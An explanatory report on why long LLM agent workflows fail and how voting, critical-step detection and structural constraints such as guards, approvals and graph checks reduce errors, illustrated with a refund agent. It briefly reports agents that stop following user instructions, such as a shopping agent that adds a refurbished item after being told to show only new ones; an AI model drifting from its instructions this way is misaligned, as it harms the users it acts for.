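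An agent's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct workflows. If it chooses uniformly at random, each of the b^L workflows has probability 1/b^L, so the sum equals the share of workflows that are correct. If it favors some calls over others, its chance of success can differ greatly from that share. Only three of the refund agent's 262,144 six-call workflows settle Ana's case, but if the 97 percent agent's first choices are the right ones, it succeeds in at least 83 percent of runs.

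*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allows the same comparison with real models. The researchers gave 14 models descriptions of 26 tools for disaster response, such as one that predicts flood depth, and asked them to plan 233 tasks. They calculate that random choices would match the right sequence of tools about once in 3,800 attempts for a plan of average length, 2.53 steps. The success rate across all the tasks would be higher, because 15 percent of them need only one tool, and a random pick gets one in 26 of those right. An agent that knew the right number of steps and picked tools at random would match about 0.6 percent of the sequences overall. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose the right tools in the right order for 82.4 percent of the tasks. When every input and every link between steps also had to be right, its score was 73.4 percent.

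This objection does not apply to the formula (1 − e)^n, because e is the probability that the model makes an error at each step, not the share of branches that are wrong.

For workflows of 20 calls, we can vary the number of tools and the error rate independently:

| Tools | Step error rate | Possible workflows | Chance of at least one wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10^60 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10^60 | 64% |
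| 3 | 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.5 billion | 64% |

An agent with 1,000 tools and an error rate of 0.1 percent has about 3 × 10^50 times as many possible workflows as an agent with three tools and an error rate of 5 percent, but its risk of error is about 32 times lower. The number of workflows depends on the branching factor b and the task length L, while the risk depends on the error rate ε and L. The two are easy to confuse because both rise as tasks get longer, even though neither causes the other. More tools would raise the risk only if they also raised ε, and whether they do depends on how models behave.

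### What remains without independence

If errors aren't independent, the step error rates no longer determine the risk, but they still limit it. Take the step with the highest error rate. Every run with a wrong call at that step contains at least one error, so the overall risk can't be lower than that rate. For the upper limit, add up the error rates of all the steps. The total counts each faulty run at least once, and counts it twice if it has two wrong calls, so the overall risk can't be higher than the total. Together,

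max εₜ ≤ P(at least one wrong call) ≤ Σ εₜ

with an upper limit of 1 if the sum is larger than that.

If a run has 20 calls and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the run contains an error can be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent. It is 5 percent if the agent misreads the request in 5 percent of runs, gets all 20 calls wrong in those runs, and makes no errors in the rest. It is 100 percent if every run contains exactly one wrong call, which is equally likely to be any of the 20. If errors are independent, the chance is 64 percent. The average number of wrong calls per run is one in all three cases, so a company that knows only this average can't tell whether nearly all its customers get error-free runs or none do.

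The range is much narrower when errors are rare. For 20 calls with a 0.1 percent error rate each, the risk of at least one error is between 0.1 and 2 percent, and assuming independence gives 1.98 percent, just below the upper limit. So even without independence, the agent with 1,000 tools has a lower risk than the agent with three tools, at most 2 percent compared with at least 5 percent, although it has far more possible workflows.

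The pessimistic conclusion can also do without independence, if we replace ε with the hazard, which is the probability that the first error occurs at a given step when none has occurred before. Writing hₜ for the hazard at step t, the chance of an error-free run is exactly

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_L)

If the hazard never falls below some minimum, say 0.5 percent, this product is at most 0.995^L, so it approaches zero as L grows, however the errors depend on one another. This argument is more robust than LeCun's because it requires only that minimum risk at every step. It no longer holds if the hazard falls toward zero. For the agent that either misreads the request or makes no errors at all, the hazard is 5 percent at the first call and zero afterwards, so further calls add no risk. If the hazard started at 5 percent and halved with each call, the total risk would stay below 10 percent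 even in an endless workflow.

### How success falls with length

Many people who quote the product rule apply it to a success rate measured on one step. Morris and colleagues do this with data from their company, MedFlow, which ran an automated workflow for 8,728 patients at three clinics in 2025. Of those runs, 97.08 percent completed. Each run contained one measured call, which created an order in the clinic's electronic health record. If such calls failed independently at the same rate, about 86 percent of runs would get through five calls and 74 percent would get through ten.

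These are projections, because the study never measured a run with five or ten calls. Most of the failures also came from outside systems and had little to do with a model's choices. For example, a doctor lacked permission to place orders in a department, or a patient's record was duplicated or deleted. In this report's terms, these are environment errors and don't count toward ε.

The success rate also varied by clinic. The first clinic completed 98.96 percent of its runs, the second all 102, and the third, part of a larger organization with complicated permissions, 88.9 percent. If we apply the product rule to each clinic separately, ten calls would all succeed 90 percent of the time at the first clinic and 31 percent at the third. Weighted by the number of patients, the three results average 79 percent, compared with the 74 percent that Morris and colleagues get from the pooled rate. The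 average is higher because failures are concentrated at the third clinic, so more ten-call workflows at the other two finish without an error. Failures may also cluster within the third clinic, since a doctor without permission to place one order probably can't place the next nine either, and that would raise the average further.

Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but planned only about 53 to 61 percent of four-step tasks correctly, depending on the prompting method. Accuracy fell steeply for all 14 models and all five methods. The product rule predicts a gentler decline. Even if "nearly perfect" meant only 95 percent, four independent steps at that rate would all be correct 81 percent of the time.

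Each step in a longer plan therefore seems to be harder than a step on its own. One reason is that later steps take their inputs from earlier ones, so the model has to keep track of which output goes where. Another is that it has to get the number of steps right. In about an eighth of the faulty plans, depending on the method, the first mistake was an unneeded step at the end. A plan also had to match the reference exactly, so a different but workable plan would count as wrong. And the models wrote their plans without running any tools, so they saw no error messages that could have revealed a mistake.

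*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper decline in HORIZON, a set of tests with progressively longer tasks. In one test, a model wrote instructions for two simulated robot arms to move colored cubes, using four basic actions such as grasping and releasing. GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6 percent of the time at the shortest length, and 40.7, 25.9 and 7.4 percent at the next three. Claude-4-Sonnet fell from 96.3 percent to 25.9, 11.1 and 3.7 percent.

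For the product rule to turn 92.6 percent into 7.4 percent, the longest tasks would need 34 times as many steps as the shortest, all equally difficult. Wang and colleagues don't describe tasks that differ that much in length. Their example is a robot that reliably moves one cube but fails completely once a task needs three steps in sequence. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/27, so each probably comes from only 27 attempts. But even if GPT-5-mini's true success rate on the shortest tasks were only 80 percent, the longest would need about 12 times as many steps. As in *DisasterBench*, the model wrote the whole plan before anything moved and could not correct it along the way.

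Wang and colleagues also found sharp declines in web browsing and operating-system tasks, where the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then collapsed. A constant error rate would instead produce the largest drop at the beginning and smaller ones after that. Initial success was also unusually high because the researchers began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which would make part of the later decline inevitable.

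A late collapse suggests that the chance of an error at each step rises as the work gets longer, which would make long workflows riskier than the product rule predicts. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to poor planning and to agents that stop following instructions. In one run, an online shopping agent filtered the results to show only new products, as the user had asked, but many pages later it put a refurbished one in the cart.

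## The case that more reliable steps make long workflows practical

More optimistic researchers start from the same product rule. They fix the success rate they want and ask how long a workflow can get before it falls below that rate. If s is the required chance of an error-free run, and H is the length at which the agent just reaches it, then (1 − ε)^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(1 − ε) = ln s, so

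H = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

The half-way point, the number of calls at which a run has a 50 percent chance of being error-free, rises from 69 at an error rate of 1 percent per call to 693 at 0.1 percent and 6,931 at 0.01 percent. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore allows workflows ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single calls. An improvement from 80 to 90 percent looks much larger on the same test but only moves the half-way point from about 3 calls to about 7.

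A shop is unlikely to accept errors in half its cases. If it wants 95 percent of runs to be error-free, H is 5 calls at an error rate of 1 percent and 51 calls at 0.1 percent. The gain is still tenfold, but Ana's six-call case is slightly too long for the less accurate agent.

### How long models can follow a given plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the error rate and so doubles H, and the smaller rise from 99.5 to 99.75 percent doubles it again. Their calculation makes the same three assumptions as LeCun's argument, but they then measured how long a task models can actually complete.

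Their task gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so any mistake is a mistake in carrying out the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. The plan is a series of these words, supplied one per turn. At each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

In the first experiment, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect at the first step. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs, which corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5 percent per turn. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding alone, but they made errors when they had to do both while keeping a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for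 more turns, although accuracy fell as runs went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes were still in the context.

The order of steps in this task is fixed, so the models had only one workflow to follow, and they still failed. Removing every choice of what to do next doesn't bring ε to zero.

Models that reason before answering did far better. Sinha and colleagues gave them a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Setting s = 0.8 in the formula converts these lengths into error rates:

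| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, yet GPT-5's list is 18 times as long. The exact lengths are uncertain because the researchers ran the most expensive models only 20 to 50 times. Adding a list of numbers is also easier in one respect than making a chain of tool calls, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches, whereas `find_order` can't run until `find_customer` returns the account number.

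Published scores for newer models come mainly from tests that also require planning. Snorkel AI, a data company, runs a leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks. In the 500-step results, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.33 percent of the tasks in full at its highest reasoning setting, 36.89 percent at "high", and 33.33 percent at the setting between the two, so more reasoning did not steadily make it more reliable. These scores show how much remains difficult when nobody supplies the plan, but not whether newer models would beat GPT-5's 2,176 additions. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, and mention the large number of possible actions as one of the difficulties their task leaves out.

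### A million moves without an error

Developers can also lower the error rate without a better model, by asking the same model several times at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the whole solution themselves start to fail beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

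In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each call to the model decides a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the current positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless it was the last disk moved, in which case the model should make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the new positions, which the software puts into the next prompt. The prompt includes no other history, so it does not get longer as the task goes on.

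For each move, the software collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong about 10 percent of the time when its answers were long and about 0.1 percent of the time otherwise.

To see how well the vote works, suppose that only two answers ever come up, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability q = 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with m + k votes to m. Its probability is p^(m+k) q^m. If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins by the same score, and the probability is q^(m+k) p^m. The first sequence is (p/q)^k times as likely as the second, whatever m is. Every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer is (p/q)^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two must eventually win, which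 gives

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + q^k)

This agrees with the formula in the paper. If steps are independent, raising it to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, p/q is 99:

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per move | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
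| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 1% |

About one more vote per move cuts the risk from 66 percent to 1 percent. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same risk. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The calculation overstates the risk when wrong votes split among several answers, because the right answer then wins more easily.

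Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and calculated that a lead of three would give at least a 95 percent chance of a perfect solution. Under the formula, that chance requires an error rate below about 0.36 percent per answer. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

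They ran the full puzzle only once, and one success is statistically compatible with any success rate above 5 percent. Better evidence for the method comes from within the run. After the third round of votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The solution would also have been perfect under a weaker rule in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

### What carries over to tool calls

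Voting works only if different samples make different mistakes. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide because many samples misread which disk was on top of a peg. The paper prints two of the wrong answers. Both make the same illegal move but describe the resulting positions differently, so the software counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer. Before the software discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

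This approach is much less reliable on some puzzles. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also used one call per move and a similar vote on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The method stopped working reliably beyond n = 11, so it could not reliably solve the 168-move puzzle with n = 12, although Meyerson and colleagues had completed a million moves with a weaker model. The error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini in Checkers Jumping was close to zero at most steps but above 50 percent at a few, whereas in the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks it was at most 8 percent at every step.

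The voting formula explains the difference. When the same wrong answer comes up 60 percent of the time and the right one only 40 percent, more votes make the result worse: the right answer has a 23 percent chance of winning if the required lead is three, and less than a 2 percent chance if it is ten. To address this, Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves ahead when its samples disagree, which can expose a mistake that the next move alone doesn't show. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle up to n = 13. But if every sample agrees on the same wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

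The refund agent could easily face such a case. If a message is signed "Ana Reyes" and gives no email address, all the samples may choose the first of the two customers with that name. A vote would not help, because asking the model ten times adds no information about which Ana wrote, but calling `ask_customer` would. Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting gave Gemma3 12B only marginal gains on the running total.

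The software also has to recognize when two answers are the same. That is easy for `issue_refund` with order 5521 and $38, but two good emails to Ana will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that adds another step that can go wrong. More than one call may also be right. If each sample is equally likely to be `find_order` or `read_policy`, reaching a lead of three takes about nine votes on average, instead of the three needed when every sample agrees. The shop then pays for about six extra model calls to choose between two acceptable answers.

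The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is easy to divide into separate steps because the model needs only the positions and the last move. A refund case can't be described so compactly, because the next call may depend on a remark Ana made three messages earlier. If the harness passes on only a summary, someone has to decide what to include, and a summary with the wrong order number would give every sample the same wrong information.

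With tools, the harness must also be able to collect votes without running every call the model proposes. This is simple for a single call, where the model proposes `issue_refund` three times and the harness runs it once. Looking several calls ahead is harder. In a puzzle, the model can work out the positions after its next eight moves, but it can't work out what `find_order` will return. The harness could run the lookups for each sample, but it couldn't do the same with refunds, because each run would issue a real one.

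Finally, the Towers of Hanoi have a known correct move at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could put the strategy in the prompt, measure the error rate beforehand and calculate how many votes they needed. The shop would have to label a sample of calls by hand to estimate ε, and the average could still hide a step like the ones in Checkers Jumping. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let models divide the work themselves, by splitting multiplication problems into smaller ones and voting on how to split them. The system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, though multiplication still has a single right answer that anyone can check.

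### When only a few decisions matter

Another argument for optimism is that L overstates the number of chances to fail. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make it against LeCun's formula for text. They divide an answer of n tokens into c key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest, which follow from the words nearby. With separate error rates for the two groups, the chance of a correct answer is about

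(1 − e_key)^c × (1 − e_non)^(n−c)

They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so that only the key tokens matter. If c grows more slowly than n, the chance of success declines more slowly than LeCun predicts. c may even stop growing, since even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, and then the chance of success would stop declining too.

Their main evidence is a study in which about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. This suggests that c is small relative to n, but not that it grows more slowly than n. If c is always 9 percent of n, the chance of success still falls exponentially, though about 11 times more slowly. If key tokens have a 1 percent error rate and the rest have none, the chance of success falls to half after about 766 tokens, compared with 69 if every token has a 1 percent error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues present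 slower growth in c as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured c and both error rates on the same test. Also, a token that depends on distant context doesn't necessarily determine whether the answer is right.

The argument also requires mistakes to be harmless outside the few places where errors cluster, because uneven error rates alone don't lower the product rule's estimate of the risk. If each of 100 calls has an error rate of 1 percent but only ten of them affect the outcome, the chance of a mistake that matters is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent for a mistake of any kind.

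*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The paper also points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80, so a long run may result from errors as well as create more chances for them. How many actions an agent can handle also depends on the kind of action. Wang and colleagues report that web agents can cope with tasks as long as those on which robot-controlling agents fail.

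However, listing only the calls that change something would miss some critical decisions. The refund agent's lookup of the wrong Ana changes nothing, but it determines who gets the money. A more direct test is to replace one action and see whether the outcome changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, took failed runs of a small research agent, had a stronger model suggest a different action at a promising step, and let the small agent continue from there. Some of the runs then succeeded. Training on the steps where this worked, which made up 16 percent of the total, raised the agent's score on a set of research questions by 37 percent, to 49.5 percent.

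The 16 percent is the share of steps used in training. The true share of critical steps could be higher or lower, because the researchers examined only failed runs and tested only steps that a model had rated as poor. Some of the rescued runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

If developers could recognize critical steps in advance, they could use votes and checks only at those steps. A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to critical steps for agents, although it did mark them in an arithmetic task. In that task, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) identified a few tokens at which a mistake always led to a wrong answer, and the model was much less certain there than elsewhere. For agents, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 runs by two agents and tried four kinds of help, such as a critic's feedback or an action written by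 a stronger model, at every step but the last. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

Their 14 measures of uncertainty predicted moderately well which runs would fail, but hardly predicted where help would be useful. For advice based on past failures, the best measure had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of helping at each step, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best step also depended on which of the four kinds of help was given, so a step may be critical for one kind and unimportant for another. Helping at a random step made successful runs worse on average, by up to 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other. However, a monitor trained on the recorded outcomes raised scores by 7.8 points on average, partly by limiting how often it interfered with runs that were going well.

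Finding the decisive mistake is difficult even after a run has failed. In tests, the best version of *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures, identified the step where it occurred in 46 percent of runs by automatically generated agent systems and 29 percent of runs by hand-built ones.

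## The case for leaving fewer workflows reachable

A developer who can't tell which step will go wrong can still make some wrong calls impossible with a structural constraint, which is a rule that software outside the model enforces. For example, the software can refuse every refund until the agent has read the policy. People who favor such rules argue that developers shouldn't leave the model to make decisions that need no judgment. The policy check always comes before the refund, so letting the model choose the order gains nothing and adds a chance of error.

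### Decisions that need no judgment

Qi and colleagues, who gave the example of an agent that might skip one of eight web pages, divide a task into deterministic and probabilistic steps. Deterministic steps, such as looping, branching and ordering calls, must run exactly as the programmer specified. Probabilistic steps, such as summarizing a text, have no single correct output. Qi and colleagues consider it a category error to give deterministic steps to a model, because each decision the model makes is a random draw. In their design, code controls the order of steps and calls the model only where the task needs reasoning or writing.

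An easier alternative is to put the rules in the model's instructions. Qi and colleagues object that the model will then follow each rule only with some probability, and that a longer list leaves less of its attention for each rule. They say models tend to stop following procedural rules first, such as running the tests before uploading a change, because these rules require keeping track of progress through the task. They cite earlier studies for this and don't measure it themselves.

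They also doubt two technical remedies. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format doesn't prevent a well-formed call at the wrong time. Having the agent write a plan before it acts doesn't help if the plan is bad, because the agent will follow it anyway.

In *Agents as Software*, an essay on research directions, Barke and Murali (2026) would leave more to the model. They write that "determinism is not the goal" and compare the model's random choices to those of a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which piece of a program runs next. Programmers can't predict its choices, but they can rely on it to stay within set limits. In the essay's refund example, the agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and tries to issue a refund. A monitor blocks the refund because the customer hasn't sent the item back, so the agent asks for confirmation of the return.

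Qi and colleagues have code choose the next call, while Barke and Murali have the model choose it and let the monitor block the call. Both proposals require someone to know the right structure in advance. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may do better in charge of open-ended work such as brainstorming. Their argument also rests on what a design can guarantee rather than on a measured gain. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) points out that the effect of control had not been tested separately from other factors in existing agent systems.

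### Restricting the next call

A developer could put six kinds of constraint on the refund agent, and they act on different quantities:

| Constraint | Options per step (b) | Length (L) | Step error rate (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer fewer tools at each step | Lower | Same | Lower if the agent would have misused a hidden tool |
| Allow only certain successors after each tool | Lower | Same, or capped if the graph has no loops | Lower if the agent would have made a forbidden move |
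| Enforce ordering rules | Lower until the agent has met the conditions | Same, plus any retries | Lower if the agent would have called a tool too early |
| Merge several calls into one | Higher if the old tools remain | Lower | Depends on the merged tool |
| Let code choose, except where judgment matters | 1 wherever code chooses | Same, but the model chooses fewer calls | Zero at the code's steps if the code is right |
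| Require approval before irreversible calls | Same | Same, plus a wait | Lower if the reviewer notices mistakes |

The simplest constraint is a shorter list of tools. If the harness offers only the four lookup tools for the first three calls and only the other four tools for the last three, b falls from 8 to 4, and the number of six-call workflows falls from 262,144 to 4^6 = 4,096. All three workflows that settle Ana's case remain. But the agent can't use `ask_customer` before its fourth call, which is a problem if a customer hasn't said which kettle is broken. Experiments are needed to find out whether a shorter list also makes the model choose better among the remaining tools.

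A graph of allowed successors limits which tools the agent can call next, based on its previous call. Suppose every case starts with `find_customer` and the harness allows two tools after each call. In a six-call workflow, the agent then has two options for each of the remaining five calls, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible workflows. There are fewer if `close_ticket` ends the case.

A weakness of such a graph is that the allowed next calls depend only on the previous call. After `find_customer`, the agent could reasonably call `find_order` and `read_policy` in either order. To allow both orders, the graph has to let `find_order` and `read_policy` follow each other, and let `issue_refund` follow either. But then the agent can also go from `find_customer` to `find_order` and then straight to `issue_refund`. In 16 of the 32 workflows, the refund is the third call, and the agent has skipped one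 of the two lookups.

*Turnslide* (2026), a paper on generating training conversations, avoids this problem by tracking the state of the system instead of the last tool. In its example, an assistant may start a car's engine only if the doors are locked and the brake pedal is down. A graph over tools permits sequences that break this rule, but a state machine blocks them by giving each call a guard. A guard is a condition on the current state that must hold before the call can run. *DART* (2026), a paper on recovery from errors, expresses the same kind of control as a list of legal moves, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

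For the refund agent, the guards are ordering rules. Ana's six required calls can occur in 6! = 720 orders if the agent makes each of them once. Adding the rules one at a time reduces the number as follows:

| Rule added | Orders left |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Find the customer before the order | 360 |
| Find the order and read the policy before the refund | 90 |
| Issue the refund before sending the email | 18 |
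| Send the email before closing the ticket | 3 |

These are the three workflows that settle Ana's case. A real agent may also repeat calls, check a payment or ask a question. If we apply the rules only as guards and allow such detours, 8,996 of the 262,144 six-call workflows remain. Only three of them close the ticket, because closing it takes all six calls and leaves none for a detour.

### Counting with a matrix

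When a constraint depends only on the previous call, we can count the remaining workflows with a matrix A that has a row and a column for each tool. The entry in row i, column j is 1 if tool j may directly follow tool i, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by itself gives the number of ways to get from one tool to another in two moves, because the multiplication adds up the routes through every tool in between. Similarly, the entries of A^(L−1) add up to the number of workflows with L calls. With eight tools and no constraint, every entry of A is 1 and the total is 8^L.

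Suppose the shop bans two writes in a row, so that the agent can't issue a refund and immediately close the ticket. The refund agent has two write tools and six others, which only read or send messages. All tools in the same group have the same successors, so we need only two numbers. Let x be the number of workflows so far that end in one of the six other tools, and y the number that end in a write. After one more call, these become

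new x = 6x + 6y

new y = 2x

since any of the six can follow anything, while a write can follow only one of the six. The first call gives x = 6 and y = 2. Five more calls bring the total to 198,720, so the ban removes only about a quarter of the six-call workflows.

As the workflows get longer, x and y come to grow by the same factor λ with each call, which means that λx = 6x + 6y and λy = 2x. Substituting y = 2x/λ into the first equation gives

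λ² = 6λ + 12

and the positive solution is λ = 3 + √21, or about 7.58. This growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it replaces b in the formula b^L for long workflows. The ban lowers it from 8 to 7.58. With exactly two successors per tool it is 2, and in a graph without loops it is 0, since every workflow must eventually end.

The growth rate is a poor guide to the number of short workflows. The ordering rules leave it at 8, because all eight tools become available again once the agent has completed the lookups, issued the refund and sent the email. Yet these rules allow only 1/22 as many six-call workflows as the ban on consecutive writes does. Even among very long workflows, they allow only about one in 240, because nearly all of these workflows use all six required tools, and the rules permit only 3 of the 720 orders in which those tools can first appear.

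### Leaving fewer choices to the model

Merging calls shortens a workflow rather than narrowing the choice at each step. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) search the records of past runs for recurring sequences of calls and turn each one into a meta-tool, a piece of code that makes the calls in order without consulting the model in between. In their example, an office agent often looks up an employee and then fetches one of her documents, so a single tool can do both.

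The meta-tool method merges a common sequence of calls into a single tool. First, someone who knows the system has to decide which sequences are equivalent, for example because two lookups give the same results in either order. The method then adds another call to a sequence only if more than half of the runs that follow the sequence continue with that call. If 80 runs find the customer and then the order, and 50 of those go on to read the policy, the meta-tool includes the policy check. On two sets of test tasks, meta-tools reduced the number of calls to the model by up to 11.9 percent.

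If the shop merges `find_customer` and `find_order`, Ana's case takes five calls instead of six. At an error rate of 5 percent per call, the risk of at least one wrong call falls from 26 to 23 percent. But Abuzakuk and colleagues keep the original tools when they add a merged one, so the number of reachable workflows rises. With nine tools, the agent has 9^6 = 531,441 possible workflows of six calls, about twice as many as before.

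The merged tool can also introduce new errors. If its code always takes the first customer with a matching name, it will choose the wrong Ana whenever she is listed first, whereas a model that saw both records might have asked which one was meant. *AgentSM* (2026), which builds similar tools for answering questions from databases, limits their size so that they don't merge into one tool that does everything.

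Letting ordinary code set the order of calls reduces the model's choices further. In Ana's case, the code could look up the customer by email address, find the order and fetch the policy. The model would then read her message and choose between refunding, refusing and asking a question. The code would issue the refund, the model would write the email, and the code would close the ticket. The workflow still has six tool calls, but the model makes two decisions instead of six. At a 5 percent chance of error per decision, the risk of at least one wrong decision falls from 26 percent to about 10 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the decisions left to the model are the harder ones.

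Developers can divide the work in several ways:

- In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a controller replies to the customer whenever the state of the conversation determines the next message. It can pass any other turn to a model, for example when the customer asks something off-script. In one conversation the controller sent every message and never called the model.
- *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes moving work from agents to code once the agents have shown how to do it. Its mostly agent-run tasks use 10,000 to 50,000 tokens each, its hybrid tasks 1,000 to 5,000, and its fully scripted tasks none.
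- *HEXIS* (2026) converts written instructions for agents into state machines. Every loop has a maximum number of repetitions and every run has a step limit, so L can't exceed a known value.

For many tasks, nobody has written the structure down. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extracts it from records of solved tasks. It finds the most common pattern of tool calls, turns it into a graph, then tries changes to the graph and keeps those that work better. The graph determines where in the workflow a tool call happens, but a model still picks the tool and its arguments during the run. The graph therefore constrains the length and order of the workflow more than the number of options at each call.

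Unlike the other constraints, approval still lets the model propose any call. The harness holds `issue_refund` until a person confirms it. Barke and Murali list a rule that each confirmation must match a specific request and can't be used twice. Without it, an approval of Ana's $38 refund could also cover a second refund. Approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the mistake. If the screen shows only an order number and $38, a refund to the other Ana looks as reasonable as the right one. Showing the email address from the original message next to the one on the account would make the mistake visible.

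### When a constraint lowers the risk

To see how a constraint affects the risk, suppose that it blocks a share c of wrong calls and no right ones. The harness refuses a blocked call, and the agent chooses again among the remaining calls in the same proportions as before. Right calls had probability 1 − ε, and the wrong calls that get through had ε(1 − c). Together these make 1 − cε, so the new step error rate is

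ε′ = ε(1 − c) / (1 − cε)

A constraint that blocks 80 percent of wrong calls lowers an error rate of 5 percent per call to an ε′ of 1.04 percent. If errors are independent, the share of 20-call runs without an error rises from 36 to 81 percent. Blocking half of the wrong calls would raise that share to 59 percent.

The formula does not include the number of workflows. If the agent never calls `check_payment`, removing that tool cuts the number of six-call workflows from 8^6 = 262,144 to 7^6 = 117,649 but does not change the risk. Requiring the agent to read the policy before issuing refunds removes all the risk if skipping that step is its only mistake, however many other workflows remain reachable.

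The assumption about the agent's second choice is optimistic. An agent that tries to issue a refund too early may have misunderstood the case, so its next choice may also be wrong. If half of its choices after a refusal are wrong, the error rate per call falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, made up of the 1 percent that gets past the constraint and half of the 4 percent that it blocks. At that rate, only 54 percent of 20-call runs are free of errors. Each refusal also requires an extra call to the model.

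Constraints can also block right calls. If a constraint blocks a share c of wrong calls and a share d of right ones, it multiplies the ratio of wrong to right calls by (1 − c)/(1 − d), so the error rate falls only if c is larger than d. For example, if a customer bought a kettle without creating an account, a rule that the agent must find the customer before the order blocks the only lookup that would work.

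A sound rule can also miss an error that matters. Barke and Murali propose checking that every argument comes from information the agent has actually received, which would stop an invented order number. But the other Ana's order number came from a real lookup. The agent found a customer, found her order, read the policy and issued a refund within the limit, so the check would not stop the $38 from going to the wrong person.

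### Checking a graph without following every path

A developer may want to know whether any path through a workflow leads to a refund without approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) presents a program that answers such questions before the agent runs. The program extracts a graph from workflows written in any of four common agent frameworks. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which step can follow which.

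Even a small graph can contain a huge number of paths. A row of 20 two-way branches has 2^20 paths, or about a million, but needs only 61 nodes and 80 edges. The program uses breadth-first search so that it doesn't have to follow each path. It marks the first step, then every step that can come next, then every step that can follow those, and it never expands a step twice. Expanding a step once is enough because the graph allows the same continuations however the workflow got there. The search examines each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

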